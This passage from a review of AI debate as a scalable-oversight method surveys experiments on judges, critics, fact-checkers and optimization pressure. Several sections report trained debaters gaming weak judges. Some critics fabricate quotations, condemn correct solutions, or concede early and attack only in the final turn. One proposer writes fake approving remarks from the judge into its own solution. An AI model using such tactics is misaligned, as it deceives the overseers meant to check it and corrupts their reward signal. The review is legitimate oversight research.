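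In the pairs where debate helped, removing the later exchanges between proposer and critic left the judge's verdict unchanged 94% to 99% of the time. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. This agrees with the one-turn result from Arnesen and colleagues, although here the critic has already read the solution, so its first statement is a kind of reply.

It is less clear that successful judges check the critic. The review of transcripts counted checking only in correct verdicts, which is weak evidence of how judges behave when a critic misleads them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems, looked at cases where the critic was wrong, and measured the judge's recall, the share of cases it should catch that it does catch. One of the judges that supposedly checked almost everything had a recall of 0.875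 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong.

The researchers suspect that judges are mostly "just rubber stamping" the critic's view. They also warn that critics make mistakes on harder problems, which are also harder for judges. If judges are rubber stamping, they benefit because the critic is usually correct, and they would have little protection against a critic that used true evidence to mislead them.

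These critics had no assigned side and could agree with the proposer. A commenter objected that this is not adversarial debate and looks more like a more elaborate form of grading. The researchers agreed that it is not adversarial and said they plan to train models in both this format and the competitive one. Their results therefore show when a weaker judge can use honest criticism, which is easier than deciding between two competing debaters.

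### When fact checks help the wrong side

A small experiment from April 2026 suggests that letting judges check a few facts can make things worse, even though it seems an obvious remedy for any tendency to accept what they are told.

For the experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 generated three fictional worlds, each described in about a page, and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, making 318 debates. Only the debaters could see the description of the world, but the judge could send a limited number of claims to a fact-checker, another copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which replied that the text supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. One judge had 70 billion parameters, the same as the debaters, and the other had 8 billion.

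| Fact checks allowed | Wrong side's wins, 70B judge | Wrong side's wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| One | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| Two | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| Five | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The author then read debates in which a judge had been right without fact-checks but wrong with them. In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, the judge checked a claim from the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. The fact-checker confirmed the claim, and the judge took this as a reason to believe the debater's conclusion.

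The larger judge was more often misled by the fact-checker itself. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but did not mention a dispute. The fact-checker should have replied that the text did not address the claim, but it answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable. Mistakes like this accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new errors. A better fact-checker could prevent many of them.

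Confirming an irrelevant claim is the more serious problem for debates with verified quotes, because the label on a verified quote can create undeserved trust in the same way, as it did in the Tangier debate. A debater trained against a judge like the smaller one might learn to fill its speeches with true claims that are easy to confirm, even if they are irrelevant. The experiment involved no training, so this is a guess.

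The numbers are small, since the larger judge's rise from 1.9% to 9.4% means 30 wrong verdicts instead of 6, and debates that repeat the same question are not independent. The questions also seem to have been easy to guess. With no checks and no knowledge of the world, the larger judge was right 98% of the time, whereas GPT-4-Turbo did no better than chance on the QuALITY questions when it saw only the question and answers. The debaters' arguments may explain much of the judge's success, but the wording of the answers may have helped too. In the published example, the correct answer gives many specific facts and figures, while the wrong one is vague.

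The larger judge made no mistakes in a further test with 20 checks per debate. But the test covered only 39 debates, and even at its error rate without checks, the judge would be expected to make fewer than one mistake in that many. The experiment does not establish how much checking would be enough.

### Resolving disagreements without a contest

Some researchers would rather remove the reward for persuasion than rely on an opponent to correct its effects. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, examined the evidence for each view and changed their answers if convinced. The judge then read the discussion and chose an answer.

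They tested this on 620 expert-level questions that two strong models had initially answered differently, with one of them right. There was no hidden text. Averaged across models and question sets, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time after a joint discussion, 57.0% after reading two independent cases and 49.2% after a debate. As in the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, most of what the judge needed was available without any replies, and here the judge did worse when the two sides argued with each other.

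In the joint discussions, the models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Always siding with the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the discussions were. The discussions' advantage over debate also disappeared with more capable judges.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest and reason reliably, but acknowledge that two models can agree on a wrong answer. When that happens, neither model has a reason to show the judge the evidence against that answer, whereas at least one side in a debate does.

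## Whether stronger optimization reverses the result

Researchers optimized the debaters behind the 2024 accuracy gains only lightly. More pressure to persuade might improve their evidence further, or finding better evidence might stop being the easiest way to win. Later studies applied more pressure, mostly to models that solve mathematics and programming problems. Training with a critic usually worked better than training without one, but the critics also learned to win without finding real errors.

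### How little pressure the 2024 experiments applied

Best-of-N changes which arguments a model presents. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of the model's outputs before and after. It is zero if nothing changes, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-N, it is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

We can derive this by ranking every argument the model might write from 0 (least persuasive) to 1 (most persuasive), so that an ordinary draft is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of N drafts then has probability density N·u^(N−1) at position u, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) under that density. The average of ln u is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N−1)/N. Tied scores make it smaller.

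The limit is about 0.6 nats for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16, and 2.5 for N = 32, the largest number Khan and colleagues tried. The limit grows with the logarithm of N, so reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 drafts of a single speech.

Khan's strongest debaters gained little from choosing among more than 16 drafts. GPT-4-Turbo's best arguments may not have been much better than its typical ones, or the scoring model may no longer have been able to tell good drafts apart. In either case, a debater trained another way might not level off at the same point.

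Best-of-N sampling can make any particular argument at most N times as likely. If a debater would write a certain misleading argument once in 1,000 attempts, choosing the best of 16 drafts would put it in at most 1.6% of speeches. Reinforcement learning can go further because each update changes the model that writes the next batch. If each update doubled the odds of the argument, ten updates would take them from 1:999 to about even. The model must first produce some version of the argument by chance, but a partly successful version is enough for later updates to build on. Training can therefore produce arguments that the original model would almost never have written.

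Arnesen and colleagues did change their model's weights, but they used only two rounds of preference training on a model with 8 billion parameters, and they penalized it for drifting from its starting point. Their final debater beat the starting model in 82.5% of debates, not far above the 77% win rate of GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 against the same model without it. The comparison is rough because the models and judges were different.

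### Training Claude to debate in 2023

In a 2023 experiment at Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 on 1,586 questions, then tested them on another 500. The experiment used the same kind of hidden-text questions and quotation checks as the 2024 experiments, but each debater made only one speech, without seeing its opponent's. The debater's main reward was the judge's raw score for its own answer minus the score for the other answer.

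Training made the debater more persuasive, and adding best-of-N increased its persuasiveness further. But the judge was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters. Its average accuracy did rise from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, but Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the right answers. A judge trained without the speeches stayed at about 67%, so the main judge was learning to read debates, not memorizing answers. Radhakrishnan thought the models of the time might be too weak for better debaters to help.

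This is the only reinforcement-learning study discussed here that reports how much debaters quoted. They could quote as much as they liked, and the amount stayed roughly constant during training. But in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the number of quoted words nearly doubled. So training to persuade doesn't always increase quotation, although Arnesen's starting model repeated itself so much that it had more room to improve.

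Radhakrishnan also read roughly 30 debates without knowing which model had written them. The debater seemed to be learning to find the best evidence for its assigned answer, whether that answer was right or wrong, though this impression comes from a small sample. In earlier runs with an untrained judge, the debater had also learned a stock opening for wrong answers, which conceded that the right answer might look correct at first glance. Training the judge alongside the debater removed the opening's advantage.

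Anthropic published three debates, all written by the fully trained debater using best-of-16 sampling. They show how an optimized debater uses real quotations, but not what training changed.

One debate is about the same Mrs. Perkins as in Arnesen's transcripts and her relationship with a man named Johnny. The debater arguing that she amuses him twice quotes a line in which he laughs and asks why she is going to Earth. It first presents the laugh as a reaction to her trick with family photographs, and later as a reaction to her fooling some pirates. The quotation passes the check both times, but the same laugh can hardly be a reaction to both. This debater was defending the correct answer but still put a genuine quotation in the wrong context.

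In another debate, the question is whether a character named Dan took a visitor, Blote, to a time machine factory or a prison. The correct answer is the prison. The debater arguing for the factory quotes a directory entry for "Time, Incorporated" and Blote's guess that they have reached the assembly area, but leaves out a barred door and Dan's remark that this is where people "do time". The opponent quotes both, but the software labelled that quotation unverified, as it does even when a quotation has only a harmless copying error. A judge that strictly followed its instructions would therefore ignore the evidence the first debater left out.

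### Selecting proposals and critiques

In July 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N on both sides of a debate to imitate training with less compute. In its main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed solutions to programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. Another copy argued against each solution and was not allowed to concede. A weaker open model then judged whether the solution was correct.

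The researchers generated 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution. For some tests, they also generated 20 replies to each critique. Once the judge had scored every combination, they could calculate what best-of-n would select without generating anything more. If a solution ranks r from the bottom in a pool of N, its chance of selection is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

In a pool of 50 solutions, best-of-10 selection raises the top solution's chance of being chosen from 2% to about 18%. The critic favours critiques that make the judge less confident in the solution, and the proposer then favours solutions that do well against those critiques.

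Without a critic, selecting the programming solutions that the judge liked best raised their win rate but made them less likely to be correct. An ordinary critic removed this effect. Solutions won less often, and the selected ones were more often correct. Letting the proposer reply improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think did not explain the gains.

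Optimizing the critic as well did not detectably change proposer accuracy. The experiment could have missed a small effect, because the estimates become noisier as selection concentrates on fewer critiques. In a follow-up analysis posted with the results, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while selecting the most damaging critique usually added little. If quotations work similarly, a judge might learn more from several typical passages than from the most persuasive one, but the experiment did not test that.

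Two of the printed critiques show what selection can reward. Both concern a program that has to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a star with N arms of length M. The proposed formula, N·M·(N·M + N − 1), is wrong. Both critiques test it on a star with two arms of length one, where it gives 6. The weaker critique's own calculation also gives 6, so it concludes that the formula is right by accident in this case. The stronger critique's calculation gives 4, so it concludes that the formula is wrong, which leaves the judge almost certain that the solution fails.

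The correct value is 5, because the walk takes one step to the first tip, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other tip. The stronger critique correctly said that the solution fails and identified an input that breaks it, but its proof was false. The judge reached the right verdict because selection favored a critique that confidently stated a false proof.

On another programming problem, optimizing the critic lowered accuracy. The strongest critique was based on the reasonable concern that rounding could mislead the program's search. By its own account, the program handled both examples it tried, yet it still included the claim that some other example would break the program.

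### Critics that condemn correct solutions

Another experiment published in July 2026 trained both the proposer and the critic with reinforcement learning. Both were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and they debated competition mathematics before a much smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Proposer accuracy rose more than in training without a critic, but the critics learned to condemn correct and incorrect solutions alike in harsh, general terms.

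In a longer version, the critic spoke last. It learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. A stronger judge did too, but the change was slower.

The main results are tentative because they come from a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that the questions were too easy for the model, and that the researchers restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason.

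Proposals improved even though the judge got worse. Arcadia Alignment explains that the judge only has to be informative on average. Suppose the judge initially accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and harsh criticism lowers these rates to 30% and 5%. If 80 of every 100 solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 84% to 43%. But the judge is still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one, so training still favours correct solutions.

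A rise in proposer accuracy therefore does not show that the arguments have become more informative. Kenton and colleagues accept this. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer, so they don't mind if the critic lies as long as that answer improves. They compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This is less reassuring when a person reads the debate and has to rely on what both sides present.

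### A longer test with stronger models

The largest of these experiments, which Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, gives the most direct evidence about stronger optimization. This is the mathematics experiment described earlier, in which the generator is the proposer. The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

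TP and FP count the correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepted, and TN and FN count the incorrect and correct solutions that it rejected. An MCC of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. MCC is useful here because a judge can't get a high score just by accepting or rejecting nearly everything.

Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily while the proposer learned to write comments in its own solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. In one example, the proposer gave a wrong answer to a counting problem and added made-up remarks from both the judge and an opponent approving its reasoning, and the real judge accepted the answer.

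With a critic, the MCC remained stable for much longer, and proposer accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling.

| Source of the training reward | Peak proposer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers, a gain of only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the stable accuracy. Without the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long. The size of the peak gain is less certain than reported, because the analysis treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

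They also disagree with Arcadia Alignment about whether the critic needs optimizing. In preliminary tests, critics that did not train alongside the proposer gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. In Arcadia's experiments, an ordinary prompted critic was enough. Training length may explain the difference. Best-of-20 can move a proposer by at most about two nats, whereas a long training run gives the proposer time to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses. The studies also used different models and tasks.

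Another of their results shows why best-of-N can underestimate the danger. They repeated the training with a fifth of the questions and found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new questions more easily than learning to solve the mathematics. They suggest that a judge may make the same kinds of mistakes on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. Best-of-N selects separately for each question, so it can't carry over a way of persuading the judge from one question to the next.

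Even this experiment does not show what unlimited optimization would do. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the proposer at about 40%. A more capable model might keep finding new tactics. Elasky and colleagues cite tests of four oversight games in which every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger. Debate did better than the other methods at the same gap in skill.

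### When training fails to produce the intended debate

Some theorists try to write rules under which misleading arguments do not pay. One difficulty is that a dishonest debater can divide its argument into many smaller claims and hide the error in one that is too hard to check. Prover-estimator debate is designed to prevent this:

1. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
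3. The prover chooses a claim on which it thinks the estimator is badly mistaken, and divides that claim further.
4. The process continues until they reach a claim simple enough for an outside checker to settle.

In theory, if the estimator's probabilities are accurate and small errors in them don't greatly change the overall answer, an honest prover's expected reward is positive and a dishonest prover's is negative.

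In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play both prover and estimator on QuALITY questions. The estimator gave each claim a probability p of being true and received a reward of −(y − p)², where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The prover earned rewards for exposing mistaken estimates and for reaching correct answers. More capable models checked the final claims.

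Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better. In one printed debate, the smaller claims have little to do with the original question, and the estimator's probabilities remain close to 50% even though it can read the passage.

Guan and Hou show that the theoretical guarantee did not carry over to the models they trained, which never learned to play as the proof assumes. Their training was not effective enough to test whether strong optimization breaks the guarantee. The KL divergence between the trained prover and its starting model stayed almost flat, so the prover barely changed. Their abstract describes agents that learn to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is a stronger claim than these results support. They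 also did not measure whether provers hid errors in claims that were hard to check.

### Real flaws that do not affect the answer

In the mathematics and programming experiments, the judge could read the whole solution, so a critic couldn't mislead it by leaving out a passage. The closest equivalent is to point out a real flaw that doesn't affect the answer. For example, a solution can skip a step and still reach the right number, and a critic that mentions only the missing step may persuade the judge to reject it.

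In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, critics learned two main tactics. They pointed out steps the proposer really had skipped or claims it hadn't justified, which persuaded the judge. They also objected to ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. Early in training, critics often acknowledged that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions.

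Pointing out a skipped step can help the judge if the gap hides an error. It misleads the judge if the final answer is correct and the judge rejects it because of the gap. The paper does not report how often each happened. The stable MCC suggests that the judge was not misled more and more often overall, but it doesn't separate the effects of different kinds of criticism.

None of the debates printed in the paper show a judge fooled by a real but immaterial flaw. In one, the proposer assumes that a quantity can reach a lower bound, and the critic correctly objects that it cannot. The flaw changes the answer, and the judge rejects the solution. In another, the critic accuses a correct solution of contradicting itself, but the judge checks the algebra and accepts it. In a third, the critic asks the judge to examine a derivative that is correct and not needed for the answer. The proposer explains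 this, and the judge accepts the solution.

Arcadia Alignment's printed critiques contain no clear case either. The critique of the random-walk formula relied on a false calculation, and the rounding critique raised a possible weakness without showing that it mattered. The closest match may come from the other July experiment, in which critics called correct solutions incomplete. Some of these complaints could be literally true, because a short solution to a competition problem is often not a complete proof. But the researchers considered them spurious and did not count how many were true.

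Critics made false claims when the judge was weak enough. Kenton and colleagues tested a judge that could not reason before answering and had to respond in under 50 words. The critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and brought proposer accuracy close to its level with the standard judge. The replies also became more aggressive, with bold type and capital letters.

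Unlike in a hidden-text debate, no software checked those quotations. The mathematics results show that training will lead critics to invent quotations if doing so works. They cannot show whether critics would turn to better evidence or to more misleading selection of true evidence once inventing quotations stopped working.

Knowing the truth also did not make critics good at conveying it to the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the correct answers. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions learned to do so reasonably well, but those rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been hard to sway, or its verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from. In either case, a debater might find the right evidence but win more easily with another tactic.

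### What word limits prevent and what they force

In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic's responses became much longer and it won on almost every question. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They attribute this to the judge's preference for long answers and the critic's ability to adapt its attack to the solution. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

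The remedy was to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalize the critic for going over, though it could still reason privately at greater length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic used more emphatic language and could occasionally dominate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

A limit also makes the critic choose what to leave out when a solution has several flaws, or one that takes a long explanation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may block substantive criticism and cause the judge to miss subtle errors.

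The harm could be greater when the text is hidden. A mathematics judge can check the solution for anything the critic leaves out, but a judge in a hidden-text debate cannot check the source. A tight cap on quotations can leave that judge no better informed even when both sides choose well, as the ten-passage example showed. Khan's debaters were already limited to 150 words per speech, so the 2024 gains came from a setting that forced a good deal of selection. Radhakrishnan's debaters had no limit on quotation and did not quote excessively, but their training was short and the judge was also learning.

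Setting separate length limits for arguments and verified quotes would help distinguish these effects. If judge accuracy fell when debaters could write longer arguments but not when they could quote more, the danger would come mainly from their commentary. None of these training studies made that comparison. Allowing more quotes could also fail to help if the judge prefers longer speeches, since a debater could fill the space with genuine but irrelevant passages.

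## Whether the result holds for harder questions and other judges

The 2024 gains in judge accuracy come from debates about short stories, where a debater who has read the story has seen all the evidence. On many questions where people might want help from AI debate, nobody has read all the evidence, and a judge who could read it might not understand it. Researchers have also tried debate on science questions, logic puzzles, health claims and detective mysteries. They did not train the debaters in any of the studies below, so the results show how debate depends on the subject and the judge, but not how training would affect the choice of evidence.

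### What makes a short story a favourable case

All the evidence is in a story of about 7,000 tokens. Both debaters can read the whole story, so if one leaves out an important line, the other can find it. Either can quote any line, and software can check that the quote is accurate. The questions also have clear right answers.

The judge's only disadvantage is that it can't read the story. GPT-4-Turbo rarely made mistakes when it could read the text, so it could usually understand the right passage. Elasky and colleagues similarly argue that debate succeeds on these stories because it brings evidence to a judge who lacks it.

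Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, doubt that the stories test much else. They note that Khan's model judges gained nothing from extra rounds and did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments. Pointing out flaws in an opponent's case may therefore bring no advantage on these questions, although debate is supposed to depend on it. They also think a tool for verifying quotes may be unrealistic in the situations debate is meant for.

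### When the evidence is a scientific literature

One claim debated in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* is that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, consistently improves the prognosis of patients in hospital with COVID-19. The claim is false. In 2020, several observational studies reported that patients who received the drug died less often, but large randomised trials found that it did not reduce deaths. A debater defending the claim could mislead the judge by citing only the observational studies, even if it quoted and reported each one accurately.

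Showing the judge more of each study would not correct this, because each study does report a benefit. The reversal rate proposed earlier would therefore detect little of the problem.

The opponent can cite the randomised trials, but the judge then has to know why they count for more. In an observational study, doctors decide who gets the drug, so the patients who get it may have been less ill to begin with, whereas a randomised trial assigns the drug by chance. The judge needs some expertise to tell which of this evidence is relevant, while a reader of the story about Teena needs no training to see that a conversation over dinner did not happen on a hike.

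A large literature can also give debaters more misleading results to cite. Suppose researchers have run 200 trials of a treatment that does nothing. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one trial in 40, or five in total, will show a benefit by luck. If each debater may cite five trials, the judge sees five that found a benefit and five that did not, even though 195 of the 200 found none.

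In the ten-passage example, a limit of five quotes each helped the judge because the debater with the wrong answer ran out after three. In this example that debater has exactly five, and in a literature ten times as large it would have about 50 favourable trials to choose from. Its opponent would have 1,950 but could still quote only five.

A debater's best reply to selectively cited trials is probably a review that pools all the trials. A debater that learned to look for such reviews would make debates more informative. But reviewers also choose which studies to include, so the other side may have a genuine review that supports its case. The judge would then have to choose between two summaries of papers it has not read.

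### Nine sets of questions

Kenton and colleagues tested how far the short-story results carry over. (Several of them later ran the 2026 training experiment on mathematics.) They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets, which fall into three groups:

- In three datasets, only the debaters could read a source text. The texts were the QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles, and experts' explanations of the answers to very difficult science questions.
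- In five datasets, nobody had a source text. The questions covered school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, a range of academic subjects, and the same difficult science questions without the explanations.
- In one dataset, the judge and debaters could all see a picture that went with a college-level question.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was used for the debaters. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. All four are now very old.

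Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy in all three groups. But consultancy is a worst-case comparison, so it is easy to beat. The researchers also compared debate with direct answering, in which the judge sees only the question and the two answers.

When the text was hidden from the judge, debate beat direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Every judge did better still when it could read the text itself. On questions that involved no hidden text, most of the benefit disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did better answering alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself. On the picture questions, debate and direct answering worked about equally well.

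Stronger debaters helped the judge less than they had in Khan's tournament. The researchers rated five debaters by persuasiveness and compared the ratings with the accuracy of a Gemini 1.5 Pro judge. On questions about a text the judge could not see, the judge was more accurate when the debaters were stronger. On the other questions, neither the ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much. All five debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with their ratings, as it had in Khan's tournament.

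One of the five debaters was Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4 selection, which seemed to make it more persuasive but did not make the judge significantly more accurate. The researchers call this "a mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method. It is weak evidence either way, since choosing among four drafts is very little optimization.

In another test, the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how developers would use debate. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, though it also rejected a few more right ones. An opponent is therefore useful even where debate does not raise overall accuracy, because a developer most needs the judge to notice when the stronger model is wrong.

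The judge's mistakes also had different causes when there was no hidden text. When judges erred in Khan's story debates, the side with the correct answer had usually chosen poor quotes, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports that honest debaters could have used the story better in 46% of its misjudged debates. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged, none of which involved hidden texts. Of the 12 about formal logic, 11 went wrong because the judge reasoned badly, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw.

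The other 12 came from a dataset of common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its answer. In two, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question, a kind of selection that needs no source text. The honest debater argued poorly in only two.

Training debaters to find better evidence would fix the typical mistakes on the stories, but it would do little to help a judge who has seen the decisive point and not understood it. Training might teach debaters to explain such points more clearly or to exploit the judge's confusion, and an experiment without training cannot show which.

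### Claims on which judges already hold views

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* uses a setting closer to an open literature. Two GPT-4o debaters argued over 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. The judges were 34 Americans with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics, who thought that people had made the virus and that vaccines and masks do not work. Each judge rated a claim true or false, questioned the debaters or a single consultant over three rounds, then rated it again.

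| Judges' beliefs | Consultancy: right before | Right after | Debate: right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |

The figures given earlier, 15.2 for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the margins by which debate beat consultancy. Debate itself improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The margin is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, and the margin for sceptics is small enough to be chance. Sceptics were nearly as accurate as mainstream judges from the start, so being sceptical did not mean being wrong about most of these claims.

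When a judge had the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

Part of the difference may come from which judges took part. The researchers chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully in the consultancies, and these judges had also had practice. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher, but careful people may learn more from any discussion.

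The sources were much less reliable as evidence than a short story. For each claim, the researchers collected web pages through Google and included unreliable ones so that the debater with the wrong answer had something to cite. GPT-4o then expanded the search snippets to give the debaters enough material, so it wrote some of the text they cited. Judges could not open the sources, and the researchers do not describe any software that checked quotations against them. The debaters themselves tagged their evidence as "verified". The researchers instructed some of the model judges to count evidence as verified if it came with a web address.

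This makes the study hard to use as evidence about selective use of true evidence. A debater could mislead the judge by citing good studies selectively, by accurately quoting misinformation, or by inventing something, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish between these. They show that an opponent can help people even when the evidence is open-ended and partly unreliable, but not whether the opponent did this by supplying studies that the other side had left out.

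The researchers also used models as judges. GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of the COVID-19 debates, about as often as the human judges. It was right in 78.5% when the researchers gave it a human judge's background and beliefs and told the debaters about them.

Only models judged the 184 claims about climate change, roughly four fifths of which were true. Consultants arguing for wrong answers sharply reduced the judges' accuracy, which was steadier under debate. GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first.

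### Discoveries that judges know little about

Most people have opinions about COVID-19, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements about each development, 100 in total, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, produced a record 59 megajoules of energy, and the false one is that it never sustained fusion. The researchers did not have experts check the statements.

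Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. They had no source text hidden from the judge, so their advantage over the judge was general ability and knowledge. A debater claiming that the fusion experiment failed also has very little true evidence to select from, so the study probably tests the judge's resistance to false claims more than to selective evidence.

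Before the debate, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) chose the true statement. Afterwards, 53 (57.6%) did, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The comparison makes debate look somewhat better than it should. The debate group started about ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It finished about nine points higher, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance with groups this small. Its final score is also not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

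Model judges mostly knew the answers already. Without any instruction about what to believe, they scored as follows:

| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically significant. The title is therefore a little too sweeping, but there was no general gain, and the smallest models did worse.

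The researchers also told judge models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained seven to ten points from debate, while the other proprietary models hardly changed. The judges had instructions to stay in character but also to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so their answers may reflect how they handled conflicting instructions.

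The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. That would explain why Khan's model judges gained so much from debates about stories they had never seen. Another possibility is that debate helps only when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters to learn from them, and Gemma may be too weak to follow them. Elasky and colleagues similarly found no benefit when the critic was not better than the judge. However, Kenton and colleagues found that, in training on mathematics, extra turns helped a weakened judge more, so weakness doesn't always make debate less useful.

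The result for human judges is mildly encouraging in the dispute about selective evidence. They were the least informed judges, yet they moved towards the truth without any quotation checks. But the debaters were not trained on human verdicts, and such training might teach a debater which false claims people find easiest to believe.

### Several judges and shared mistakes

The same study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tests an idea about judges who make predictable mistakes. According to it, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce this risk.

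Diversity matters because adding judges does not help if they all make the same mistakes. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three judges is right 65% of the time, and a majority vote of seven is right 71% of the time. If all seven make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

The experimental results are roughly consistent with this. The researchers combined the judges' individual answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident judges. The accuracy of this vote rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not increase accuracy further.

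Among models, discussion helped only when the judges differed. After discussing the debate, panels of seven different judges improved in accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of three copies, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The diverse judges also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas made the difference.

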